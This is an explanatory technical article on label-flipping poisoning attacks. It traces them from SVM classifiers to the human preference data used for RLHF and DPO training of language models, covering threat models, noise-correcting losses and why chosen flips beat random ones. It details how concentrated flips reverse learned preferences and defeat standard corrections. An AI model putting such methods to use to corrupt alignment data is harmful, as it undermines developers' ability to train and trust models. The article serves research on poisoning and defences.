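# Label-flipping attacks on classifiers and what they teach about poisoned preference data

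## What is a label-flipping attack, and how does a preference label resemble a class label?

A label-flipping attack corrupts a machine-learning system by changing labels in its training data. The usual example is a spam filter, which learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate and then sorts unmarked ones. An attacker changes some of the marks but leaves the emails themselves alone, so the filter learns from wrong answers. Label flipping is one kind of data poisoning, which also includes rewriting training examples or adding new ones. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers on poisoning, uses the term "label-flip" only for attacks that modify labels and nothing else.

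Researchers first developed the attack in 2011 and 2012 for the support vector machine, a classifier then in wide use. The subject now extends to language models, which developers train partly on comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. That mark is also a label with two possible values, so anyone who can change it can flip it. Whether the older results apply to these preference labels depends on how similar they are to class labels. For one simplified but fairly realistic kind of model, the two are the same mathematical object.

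### The threat model

Take a problem with two classes, so that each training example $x_i$ carries a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1. A flip replaces $y_i$ by $-y_i$. The attacker may flip at most $L$ labels, the flip budget. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, write the attack as a maximisation:

$$\max_{z \in \{-1,+1\}^n} \; \text{error}(f_z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \#\{i : z_i \neq y_i\} \le L.$$

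$z$ is the tampered list of labels, and $f_z$ is the classifier trained on it. The error is measured against the true labels. In this version, every flip counts equally toward the attacker's limit. The earlier *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) gives each flip its own weight and caps the total, so flipping a riskier label can count for more. Its experiments set every weight to 1, so they don't test unequal weights.

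The attacker in these papers knows a great deal: the whole training set, the learning algorithm and its settings. Few real attackers do. Security researchers call this the white-box case and defend it as a worst-case analysis, useful above all for testing defences. An attacker with less knowledge can train a stand-in model on similar data, compute the best flips against the stand-in, and hope that they work on the real system too. Studies of preference data make similarly generous assumptions. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, give the attacker the exact features that the model uses to represent each answer. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general name for training on human comparisons; "offline" means that the comparisons already exist when training starts.)

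The defender knows much less. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the defender has the possibly tampered dataset and an upper limit on the number of flips, but no clean data to compare against.

An indiscriminate attack tries to raise the overall error rate. On a test set with equal numbers from both classes, a classifier with 50% error does no better than guessing, so the attacker has nothing left to gain. A targeted attack tries to change particular predictions, such as those for one fraudulent sender's emails, and may leave overall accuracy almost intact. With a language model, the target is more often a behaviour. Yang and colleagues specify an entire target model and look for the fewest flips that bring the trained model within a set distance of it. They also treat a version with a cap on flips. The support vector machine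 papers instead maximise the damage within a fixed budget of flips.

In both problems, an attacker chooses which labels to flip for the effect the flips will have. The natural comparison is random flipping, where each label is equally likely to be flipped, whatever the example. Most earlier work on wrong labels dealt with random flips.

### Who can reach the labels?

Many systems invite outsiders to supply labels. Collaborative spam filters retrain on their users' reports, so an attacker needs only an account behind the same filter. Xiao and colleagues describe an adversary who flags every legitimate email as spam while the defender is collecting data; the resulting filter may block all legitimate mail. PDFRate, an online tool for detecting malicious PDF files, asked users to confirm or correct its verdicts, which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues identify as another opportunity for attack. They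 also mention "crowdturfing" sites, which pay people to run spam campaigns. Researchers collect training data from these sites to detect such campaigns, and the sites' administrators can pollute that data.

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that ordinary computer security works by keeping outsiders out, whereas people who build datasets often invite them to contribute. One incident in the survey by Cinà and colleagues comes close to a real label attack: extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to poison Google's image search. Because they supplied the images as well as the tags, this was injection rather than flipping.

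Paid annotators have the most direct access. Some carelessly mislabel examples, mostly hard ones, but a malicious annotator can deliberately mislabel easy ones. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider a malicious annotator arguably the most realistic threat to preference data. This annotator receives a prompt and two answers and returns one binary judgement, but cannot edit either the prompt or the answers, or add new pairs.

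The example of a dishonest annotator supports the restriction to flips, but it fits the budget less well, because an annotator can falsify only the pairs they are assigned. An attacker who can flip any $L$ labels in the dataset and knows everyone else's labels is more like someone who can edit the finished file. Results under the standard threat model are therefore closer to an upper limit on what one dishonest annotator could do than to a forecast.

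### Scores, margins and losses

A linear classifier gives each example a score,

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ is a list of numbers describing the example (its features), $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant, the intercept. A positive score means class +1 and a negative score class −1. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary. The quantity $y f(x)$ is the margin: positive when the example lies on the correct side of the boundary, and larger the further in it lies.

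Training means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make a total penalty small. The support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss,

$$\ell_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\; 1 - y f(x)),$$

which is zero once the margin reaches 1 and grows in a straight line below that. The full SVM objective is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \ell_{\text{hinge}}(x_i, y_i)$. Its first term keeps the weights small and the constant $C$ sets the price of errors. With a kernel, a function that replaces the inner products between examples by another measure of similarity, the same method can draw curved boundaries.

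Logistic regression uses a smoother penalty, the logistic loss:

$$\ell_{\text{log}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right) = -\log \sigma(y f(x)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$, called the logistic function or sigmoid, turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, which logistic regression uses as the probability of class +1. The logistic loss gets very close to zero for large margins but, unlike the hinge loss, never reaches it. When the margin is negative, both losses grow by close to one unit for each unit the margin decreases. A label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore produces a large loss, and training moves the weights to reduce it.

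### From comparisons to a trained language model

Now let $s$ be a prompt and let $a$ and $a'$ be two answers. A preference pair consists of these three texts and a label $y$, which is +1 if the annotator preferred $a$ and −1 if they preferred $a'$. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons, supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(s,a)$ and that

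$$P(a \text{ preferred to } a') = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)} + e^{r(s,a')}} = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,a')\big).$$

Equal rewards give an even chance. A lead of 2 gives about 88%.

Nobody observes the reward, so developers estimate it. A reward model is a model that they fit to the recorded preferences by making them as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(y_i\,[\,r(s_i,a_i) - r(s_i,a_i')\,]\big).$$

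The language model then trains against this estimate. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to prompt $s$; in this role researchers call the model a policy. Training looks for a policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(s,a)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs.

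Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{Z(s)}.$$

$Z(s)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $s$ add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

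$Z(s)$ is awkward to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(s)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the language model alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\left( y_i\, \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i' \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i' \mid s_i)} \right] \right),$$

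with $\theta$ standing for the parameters of the model in training.

### Preference learning as classification

Suppose the reward is linear in some fixed features of the prompt and answer, $r(s,a) = w \cdot \psi(s,a)$. Then

$$r(s,a) - r(s,a') = w \cdot d, \qquad d = \psi(s,a) - \psi(s,a').$$

The vector $d$ is the feature difference. With a linear reward, each pair contributes $-\log\sigma(y\, w \cdot d)$ to the reward-model loss. This is the logistic loss of a linear classifier with example $d$, label $y$ and zero intercept, so fitting a linear reward to preferences is logistic regression on feature differences, with no further assumptions.

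The preference model has no intercept because a constant added to every reward raises both answers equally and drops out of the comparison. The order in which a dataset lists two answers is also arbitrary, so swapping them has to turn a probability $p$ into $1-p$, which a nonzero intercept would prevent. In a spam filter, an attacker who flips labels only from spam to legitimate can shift the threshold towards letting everything through. Preference pairs have no threshold to shift and no real classes to unbalance, so flips can only change the direction or length of the weight vector.

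Since $y$ and $d$ appear in the loss only as the product $yd$, flipping the label has the same effect on the loss as reversing the sign of $d$. In an invented example, two features measure an answer's accuracy and its length. Answer A is accurate and short, with features (0.8, 0.3), and answer B is less accurate and longer, with features (0.3, 0.5). The difference is $d = (0.5, -0.2)$. With current weights $w = (2, 1)$, A has reward 1.9 and B has 1.1, and the gap of 0.8 gives A a probability of $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ of being preferred. The annotator chose A. The table shows how that label and its flip each affect one step of gradient descent with step size 1. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves the weights a little against the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

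| | Label says A | Label flipped to B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed difference $yd$ | (0.5, −0.2) | (−0.5, 0.2) |
| Margin | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Logistic loss | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Gradient | (−0.155, 0.062) | (0.345, −0.138) |
| Weights after the step | (2.155, 0.938) | (1.655, 1.138) |
| Probability that A is preferred | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training on the true label puts more weight on accuracy and less on length, while training on the flipped label does the reverse. An email with features (0.5, −0.2) and label +1 would produce the same numbers in a logistic spam filter without an intercept.

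Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives (0.5, −0.2), which is the feature difference itself. Yang and colleagues prove that for a linear reward, a flip always shifts the gradient by the signed feature difference, whatever the current weights. The hinge loss is less regular. For the same vector, it would be 0.2 with the true label and 1.8 with the flipped one, and the gradient would shift by twice $d$, because the score lies between −1 and 1 and both labels give a nonzero gradient. For an example with a margin above 1, the true label gives a zero gradient and the shift is only $d$. The effect of a flip on an SVM therefore depends on where the boundary currently lies, so preference learning is simpler in this respect.

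DPO also reduces to logistic regression if the language model is a log-linear policy, with $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \psi(s,a)}$. The normalising constants cancel again, and the quantity inside the sigmoid becomes $y\beta(\theta \cdot d - c)$, where $c$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the reference model's probabilities for the two answers. If the reference model is also log-linear, with parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, then $c = \theta_{\text{ref}} \cdot d$ and the expression simplifies to $y\beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}) \cdot d$. This is again logistic regression without an intercept, but the learned weights are the change from the reference model's parameters.

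How well this reduction holds in practice depends on which parts of the model are trained. A common way to build a reward model is to replace a language model's word-output layer with a linear layer. Kusaka and colleagues analyse the case where only the new layer is trained, and the reduction is exact in that case. If the layers underneath are trained too, the features change during training, and so does the vector that a flip reverses. Yang and colleagues show that the effect of a flip still has an exact formula, with gradients of the model in place of fixed features, but its value changes from step to step. A log-linear policy is a much greater simplification, since real language models compute their probabilities word by word through many nonlinear layers.

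### Where the likeness ends

A spam label is usually right or wrong, whereas a preference label records an opinion. In the worked example, the Bradley–Terry model gives an honest annotator a 31% chance of preferring B. If one does, the dataset contains the same label that an attacker would have planted. A "clean" label can therefore only mean the one that the annotator would have given without interference. Yang and colleagues list difficult judgements, scarce experts and systematic differences between annotators among the ordinary sources of such noise. Kusaka and colleagues include the noise in their theory by giving each pair a probability of receiving either label, which the attacker then changes. If a pair has $m$ annotators, one dishonest vote moves the recorded share by $1/m$, so an attack can shift a pair's label partially instead of flipping it completely.

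The trained models also differ in how they are used. A spam filter's owner uses its predictions directly, so its error rate measures the damage. A reward model is used to train a language model, and the damage can shrink or grow during that training. *RLHFPoison* (2023), which tampered with the preference labels used to train a reward model, reports that higher reward model accuracy on safety comparisons did not reliably improve the final language model's safety behaviour. An indiscriminate attack on such a system also has no obvious definition, because free text has no single error rate to raise.

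### A short history

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), which its abstract calls a "preliminary investigation", showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM. It also proposed a correction to the kernel matrix as a defence. Cinà and colleagues credit this line of work, by Battista Biggio and co-authors, as the origin of label-flip poisoning. The 2012 paper by Xiao and colleagues cites the 2011 paper and replaces its heuristic with an optimisation problem under a budget. The two groups later wrote together the paper whose threat model appears above. It revises both attacks and adds two new ones.

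*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012), a more famous paper from the same period, is sometimes confused with these. It describes a different attack, which injects specially crafted training points instead of flipping existing labels.

Attacks on preference data divide in the same way. *RLHFPoison* (2023) manipulated labels, on models of up to 13 billion parameters, while *Best-of-Venom* (2024) injected new preference pairs. The theoretical papers that followed cite the older literature unevenly. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) cites Biggio's 2012 paper for the general danger of poisoning. Kusaka and colleagues cite the 2012 SVM label-flip attack and call their own setting analogous, but maintain that learning a reward from pairs has a distinct structure. The May 2026 attack paper by Yang and colleagues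 cites neither the SVM label-flip papers nor Kusaka's, although it also studies which binary labels to flip in a fixed dataset.

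## Why do chosen flips do more harm than random ones?

Angluin and Laird set out the standard model of random flips in 1988: each label flips independently with probability η, the flip rate, which is below one half. Suppose that honest annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$. The recorded label favours A in two cases: the annotator chose A and the label survived, or the annotator chose B and the label flipped. The probability of a recorded label for A is therefore

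$$q = (1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p) = (1-2\eta)p + \eta.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)(p - \tfrac12)$. When η is below one half, the factor $1-2\eta$ is positive, so the answer that was ahead stays ahead by a smaller margin. At η = 0.2, an 80% preference becomes 68%.

Detecting a smaller lead takes more labels, roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the lead. A flip rate of 0.2 therefore multiplies the number needed by about 2.8, and a rate of 0.4 multiplies it by 25. A flip rate of 0.2 also turns an 80% preference into a 68% one, which reduces the reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model from 1.39 to 0.75. Even a unanimous preference appears as only 80% at that rate, so no fitted difference should exceed 1.39. In DPO, smaller differences leave the trained model closer to the reference model.

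Some datasets have a different flip rate for each class. Users of a spam filter, for example, might report legitimate newsletters as spam more often than they make the opposite mistake. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues show that if positive labels flip at rate $\rho_+$ and negative labels at rate $\rho_-$, an example that is truly positive with probability $p$ is recorded as positive with probability $q = (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)p + \rho_-$. Unequal rates can change which label is in the majority. With $\rho_+ = 0.3$ and $\rho_- = 0.1$, an example must be truly positive with probability above two thirds before most of its recorded labels are positive. Preference pairs largely avoid this problem because the order of the two answers is arbitrary, but it would return if annotators habitually clicked the first answer and the dataset kept the original order.

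The reasoning so far treats each comparison separately. But a model has to fit every comparison with one set of weights, so random flips can pull those weights in a wrong direction even if the majority label for each comparison stays the same. Natarajan and colleagues note that training on flipped labels with an unmodified loss holds promise only for the squared loss and for a plain count of errors, so they modify the other losses.

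### A loss that cancels random flips

The idea is to find a new loss $\tilde\ell$ whose average over the random flips equals the original loss on the true label. Let $t$ be the classifier's score. With equal flip rates, the requirement for each true label $y$ is

$$(1-\eta)\,\tilde\ell(t,y) + \eta\,\tilde\ell(t,-y) = \ell(t,y).$$

This gives two equations, one for each value of $y$, and solving them produces

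$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(t,y) - \eta\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-2\eta}.$$

The earlier preference pair, with a margin of 0.8, had a logistic loss of 0.37 for the true label and 1.17 for the flipped one. At η = 0.2, the corrected losses are 0.10 and 1.44. The label is true four times in five and flipped once in five, so the corrected loss averages 0.37, the same as the loss without any flips.

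For the logistic loss, the formula simplifies to

$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \ell(t,y) - \frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}\,y t,$$

so the correction subtracts a fixed multiple of the margin. Subtracting a straight line does not affect curvature, and the loss stays convex, which means that gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum of a linear model. The hinge loss does not stay convex, and Natarajan and colleagues have to approximate it. The corrected loss can also be negative when the original cannot, as *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out. At η = 0.2 and a margin of 3, the corrected logistic loss is about −0.95.

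Natarajan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a model trained by minimising the corrected loss on flipped labels comes close to the lowest loss that the same kind of model could reach on clean labels. The amount of data needed depends on the flip rate η, since one part of the error bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\eta)$. On an artificial dataset with two cleanly separated classes, their classifier reached 98.5% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped. Results were worse on six small benchmark datasets. On the heart disease dataset, accuracy was 83% at a flip rate of 0.2 but 57% at 0.4, about the same as always guessing the more common class (about 56%). The theory covers every flip rate below one half, but a few hundred examples are of little help at a rate of 0.4.

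*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) carries the correction over to preference pairs. Its method, rDPO, puts the DPO loss in place of $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y) - \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(-y)}{1-2\eta}.$$

An older remedy, cDPO, uses label smoothing, which adds the second term instead of subtracting it and omits the division. That sum is the average loss of a label that flips at rate η, so smoothing has the same average effect as another round of random flips. In the example above, smoothing would move the recorded 68% to about 61%, whereas rDPO moves it back to 80%. In the paper's experiments with Llama-2-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers against the preferred answers in the dataset. rDPO had a significantly higher win rate than either DPO or cDPO. The paper leaves open how rDPO compares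 with other heuristics, such as flipping some labels back.

Both corrections assume that the flips are independent, that their rate is known or can be estimated, and that the rate does not depend on the example. The rate is hard to estimate for preferences because honest annotators disagree. A 68–32 split could come from an honest 68% preference with no flips, an 80% preference with a flip rate of η = 0.2, or a unanimous preference with η = 0.32.

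An attacker breaks the assumption about individual examples. Natarajan and colleagues mention deliberate corruption in their introduction as an example of noisy labels, citing the 2011 paper on support vector machines, but their theorems don't cover it. In their conclusion, they leave adversarially chosen flips to future work.

### What an adversary can force

Learning theory has studied such adversaries since the 1980s, mostly within probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. In this framework, an unknown rule from a known class determines every clean label. The learner must output a hypothesis, its guess at the rule, that is probably close to correct whatever the distribution of examples. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that many algorithms can be adapted to reach arbitrarily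 high accuracy under random flips at any fixed rate below one half. Under adversarial noise, the noise rate limits the accuracy, and more data does not raise that limit.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), proved such a limit for Valiant's model of malicious errors. Each time the learner asks for an example, the adversary gets control with probability η and may then return anything. The proof uses two rules that disagree about two examples, $u$ and $w$, and agree about all others. Under rule 1, $u$ is positive and $w$ is negative, and under rule 2 the reverse is true.

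Suppose that rule 1 is true and that $u$ makes up a fraction ε of the positive examples. Whenever the adversary gets control of a positive example, it returns $w$ instead. The learner then sees $u$ among the positives with frequency $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ and $w$ with frequency η. If rule 2 is true, the adversary does the same with $u$, and the two frequencies change places. At $\eta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ they are equal, and since the adversary treats negative examples in the same way, the two cases produce identical data. The learner has to guess, and a wrong guess costs an error of at least ε. Solving for ε gives the lower bound

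$$\text{error} \ge \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

With 10% malicious examples, that is about 11%. The adversary in this proof changes inputs as well as labels, because it shows $w$ as a positive example where an honest draw would usually have given a different input.

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, gave the adversary more power. The adversary sees the whole sample, then picks which examples to remove and replaces them with whatever it likes. The number of replacements is random but averages a fraction η of the sample. The lower bound on error rises to 2η, and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, explains why. Suppose that one example $x^*$ accounts for a fraction 2η of the data and that two possible rules disagree only about it. The adversary makes half of the labels on $x^*$ wrong by corrupting a fraction η of the data. Those labels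 now look like coin tosses under either rule. A hypothesis that gives $x^*$ a fixed label will be wrong about it under one of the two rules, and its error will then be 2η.

This argument doesn't require the adversary to change the inputs. Blanc confirms that the 2η bound also holds for "nasty classification noise", where the adversary may only change labels. This noise model is the closest match in learning theory to a label-flipping attack with a flip budget.

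Xiao and colleagues summarise the two lower bounds as η/(1−η) for "stochastic" label noise and 2η for adversarial label noise. "Stochastic" is misleading because the first bound comes from the malicious model, where the adversary controls a random set of examples but chooses what to do with them. Truly random flips have no such lower bound. "Label noise" is also too narrow, since the adversary may replace the inputs as well.

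| Noise model | What decides which examples change? | Can inputs change? | Lowest error any learner can guarantee, with fixed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, η < ½ | Chance | No | Approaches 0 with enough data |
| Malicious | Chance | Yes | η/(1−η) |
| Nasty | Adversary | Yes | 2η |
| Nasty classification | Adversary | No | 2η |

The last column assumes that the hypothesis always answers the same way on the same example. A randomised hypothesis can instead toss a coin on $x^*$ and be wrong half the time under either rule, for an error of η. Blanc constructs a learner that gets arbitrarily close to η for every class of rules that is learnable without noise, as long as the adversary changes only labels. When no single example carries much weight, a randomised hypothesis can be converted into a fixed one with nearly the same error. In a preference dataset where every pair appears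 only once, η is therefore probably the more relevant of the two lower limits on the error.

Learning can also be computationally much harder under nasty noise, where the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, than under malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some problems with a known distribution of inputs can be learned efficiently with malicious noise at rate η, but that no efficient algorithm reaches 51% accuracy on them with nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. The factor of a thousand can be made arbitrarily large. They built these problems from cryptographic components, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary datasets.

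The theory also limits the harm that chosen flips can do to a learner that outputs the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest training labels. The true rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, so the learner's hypothesis disagrees with at most η, and the two differ on at most 2η of the sample. Chosen flips therefore can't push the learner's error rate much beyond 2η. But finding that hypothesis usually takes an impractical amount of computation, and neither support vector machines nor reward models are trained this way. The argument also assumes that the labels follow a rule perfectly before any are flipped, and preference labels don't.

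### Two hundred flips, ten types of comparison

An invented dataset shows how much the last condition matters. It has ten types of comparison, each with 80 labels favouring answer A and 20 favouring answer B. For simplicity, the model learns each type separately and prefers whichever answer has more labels. The attacker can flip 200 labels, a fifth of the dataset.

Random flips at this rate hit about 16 of the 80 labels for A and 4 of the 20 for B in each type. That leaves 64 + 4 = 68 labels for A. The standard deviation is about 4, so A's count in a type would have to fall more than four standard deviations below its average before B took the lead. The model almost certainly still prefers A in all ten types.

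An attacker can choose both the direction of the flips and where to concentrate them. A random flip sometimes turns a label for B into a label for A, which undoes part of the damage, and an attacker can avoid such flips. But if the attacker turns 20 labels against A in every type, A still leads 60 to 40 everywhere. Concentrating the flips does more harm, because 31 flips in one type put B ahead 51 to 49, and 200 flips are enough to do this in six types.

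| How 200 flips fall | Labels for A afterwards | Types overturned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | About 68 in every type | 0 |
| All against A, spread evenly | 60 in every type | 0 |
| All against A, 31 in each of six types | 49 in six types, 80 in four | 6 |

On new comparisons with honest labels, the model matched the annotators' choices 80% of the time before the attack, 80% after random flips, and 44% after the concentrated attack.

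Flipping a fifth of the labels has overturned six tenths of the types, more than the 2η of the PAC argument. The excess arises because 20 of the 100 honest labels in each type already favoured B, so the attacker needed fewer flips to create a majority for B. Had all 100 favoured A, overturning a type would have taken 51 flips, and the budget would have covered only three types. In general, overturning a type with honest preference $p$ takes slightly more than a fraction $p - \tfrac12$ of its labels, so a flip rate η can overturn up to about $\eta/(p-\tfrac12)$ of the types. For $p = 1$ this is 2η, and for $p = 0.6$ it is 10η. Close preferences take few flips to reverse, but reversing them also matters less, since many annotators already held the opposite view.

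Now suppose that the defender knows that exactly a fifth of the labels are wrong and trains with the corrected loss. In each type, the loss fits the preference

$$\hat p = \frac{q-\eta}{1-2\eta},$$

which is the random-flip formula solved for $p$. After random flips, $\hat p = (0.68-0.2)/0.6 = 0.8$, and the correction works perfectly. After the concentrated attack, it gives $(0.49-0.2)/0.6 = 0.48$ in the six overturned types, and the model still prefers B. In the four types that the attacker left alone, it gives $(0.8-0.2)/0.6 = 1$. The model treats an 80% preference as a certainty, and since no finite reward difference produces a probability of 1, training keeps pushing the two rewards apart until something else stops it.

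A better estimate of η would not help. For any η below one half, the formula leaves a 50% preference unchanged and moves all others further from 50%, so the corrected preference stays on the same side as the recorded one. Random flips at these rates never change the majority, so a correction designed for them does not reverse it. The correction can even help an attacker who makes more flips in fewer types. With 40 flips in each of five types, each type ends up with 40 labels for A, and the correction lowers that 40% to 33%.

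The defender doesn't know the flip rate in each type. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a more general corrected loss that lets the flip rates differ between examples. When they don't differ, it reduces to the formula of Natarajan and colleagues. In the six overturned types, the attacker flipped 31 of 80 labels for A, a rate of 0.3875, and none for B. With those two rates, the correction gives $0.49/(1-0.3875) = 0.8$, the honest preference. But a defender who knew them would already know where the attack was, and they can't be worked out from the average rate, which is 20% whether the flips are spread over ten types or concentrated in six.

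A real reward model uses the same weights for all its comparisons, so flips in one type also change its predictions for others. Training on the four untouched types might move predictions for some of the six back towards A, or the flips in the six might move predictions for the four away from A. To find the most damaging flips, the attacker then has to work out how each one changes the trained model instead of just counting votes.

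## How does an attacker choose which labels to flip against a support vector machine?

For a support vector machine, the 2015 paper by Xiao and colleagues writes the attacker's task as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

$$\max_{z} \;\; \tfrac12\|w_z\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i f_z(x_i)\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad (w_z, b_z) = \arg\min_{w,b} \;\; \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-z_i (w\cdot x_i+b)\big)$$

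and at most $L$ of the labels $z_i$ differ from $y_i$. The second line is ordinary SVM training on the tampered labels $z$, which the defender carries out without knowing about the attack. The first line is the attacker's goal. It uses the same formula with the true labels $y$, and maximises it. The attacker therefore wants a classifier that fits the tampered labels well and the true ones badly. The hinge loss on the training examples stands in for the error rate on future examples, which the attacker can't compute either.

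Training also produces a number $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$ for each example, and these numbers determine the classifier:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i K(x_i, x) + b.$$

For a linear SVM, the kernel $K$ is the inner product $x_i \cdot x$, and the weight vector is $w = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i x_i$. An example with a margin above 1 has $\alpha_i = 0$ and no influence on the boundary. An example with a margin below 1 has the maximum value, $\alpha_i = C$, and one with a margin of exactly 1 can have any value from 0 to $C$. Flipping an example's label can move its margin from above 1 to below 1, which raises its $\alpha_i$ from 0 to $C$ and causes the other examples' values to shift.

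### Why nobody computes the best flips

The direct method is to try every set of flips. In their 2012 paper, Xiao and colleagues tried this for 20 flips among 300 examples, which gives more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation.

A greedy search takes far less computation than trying every combination of flips. The attack in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) retrains the classifier after each possible flip, keeps the flip that most raises the error on a validation set, and repeats. Choosing 20 flips among 300 examples this way requires training the classifier 5,810 times. But the search can miss two flips that do little damage unless made together.

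The 2015 paper by Xiao and co-authors states that choosing the flips is an NP-hard subset selection problem. A fast general method for any NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of other problems that have resisted fast methods for decades. The 2012 paper by Xiao and co-authors notes that even the simplest two-level problems, which use only linear formulas, are NP-hard. Neither paper proves that the SVM attack itself is NP-hard.

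The closest proof concerns a targeted attack. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu S and colleagues (2025) look for the fewest label flips that would let some linear classifier fit every training label and put a chosen target point in the class the attacker wants. They show that a fast method for this would also solve the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of points that touches every line in a network of points joined by lines.

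A triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3 can be turned into a training set. Each corner becomes a negative example with a feature of its own, so its score is $w_1$, $w_2$ or $w_3$. Each side becomes a positive example with the features of its two corners and one extra feature, so the side between corners 1 and 2 has the score $w_1 + w_2 + w_4$. The target has only the extra feature, so the attacker needs $w_4 < 0$ to make it negative. The side can then have a positive score only if $w_1$ or $w_2$ is positive, which requires flipping the label of a corner. The attacker could flip the side's label instead, but that also takes one flip. The attack with the fewest flips therefore flips the smallest set of corners that touches every side. A triangle needs two, but nobody knows a fast way to find the smallest set for large networks.

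The published proof sketch has a gap because it also allows the classifier an intercept. If the intercept is −1 and all four weights are 0.9, the corners and the target score −0.1 and the sides score 1.7, so the attacker needs no flips. The gap is easy to close by adding enough positive examples with all features at zero, which force the intercept to be at least zero.

NP-hardness describes the worst inputs, and real datasets may be easier. How strongly training responds to a flip also matters. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that for an SVM without an intercept, every $\alpha_i$ equals $C$ whatever the labels are, provided $C$ is small enough. Specifically, each training example's absolute kernel values with all the training examples must add up to at most $1/C$. No margin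 can then exceed 1, so every example always has its maximum influence.

Flipping a label in such a machine only reverses that example's contribution to a score. Suppose that six examples contribute 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1 to the score of a test point, for a total of 10. Flipping one of the 3s lowers the score to 4, and flipping the other lowers it to −2, which changes the prediction. No single flip could have done this. The attacker only has to sort the contributions and flip the labels with the largest ones first.

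For larger $C$, a flip also changes the influence of other examples, so sorting no longer works. An exact method also exists for this case, which replaces the inner training problem with the equations its solution must satisfy and passes the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe it as practical only for a few hundred training examples. It also looks for flips that change one prediction, while the SVM attacks below try to raise the overall error rate.

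### Eight points and two flips

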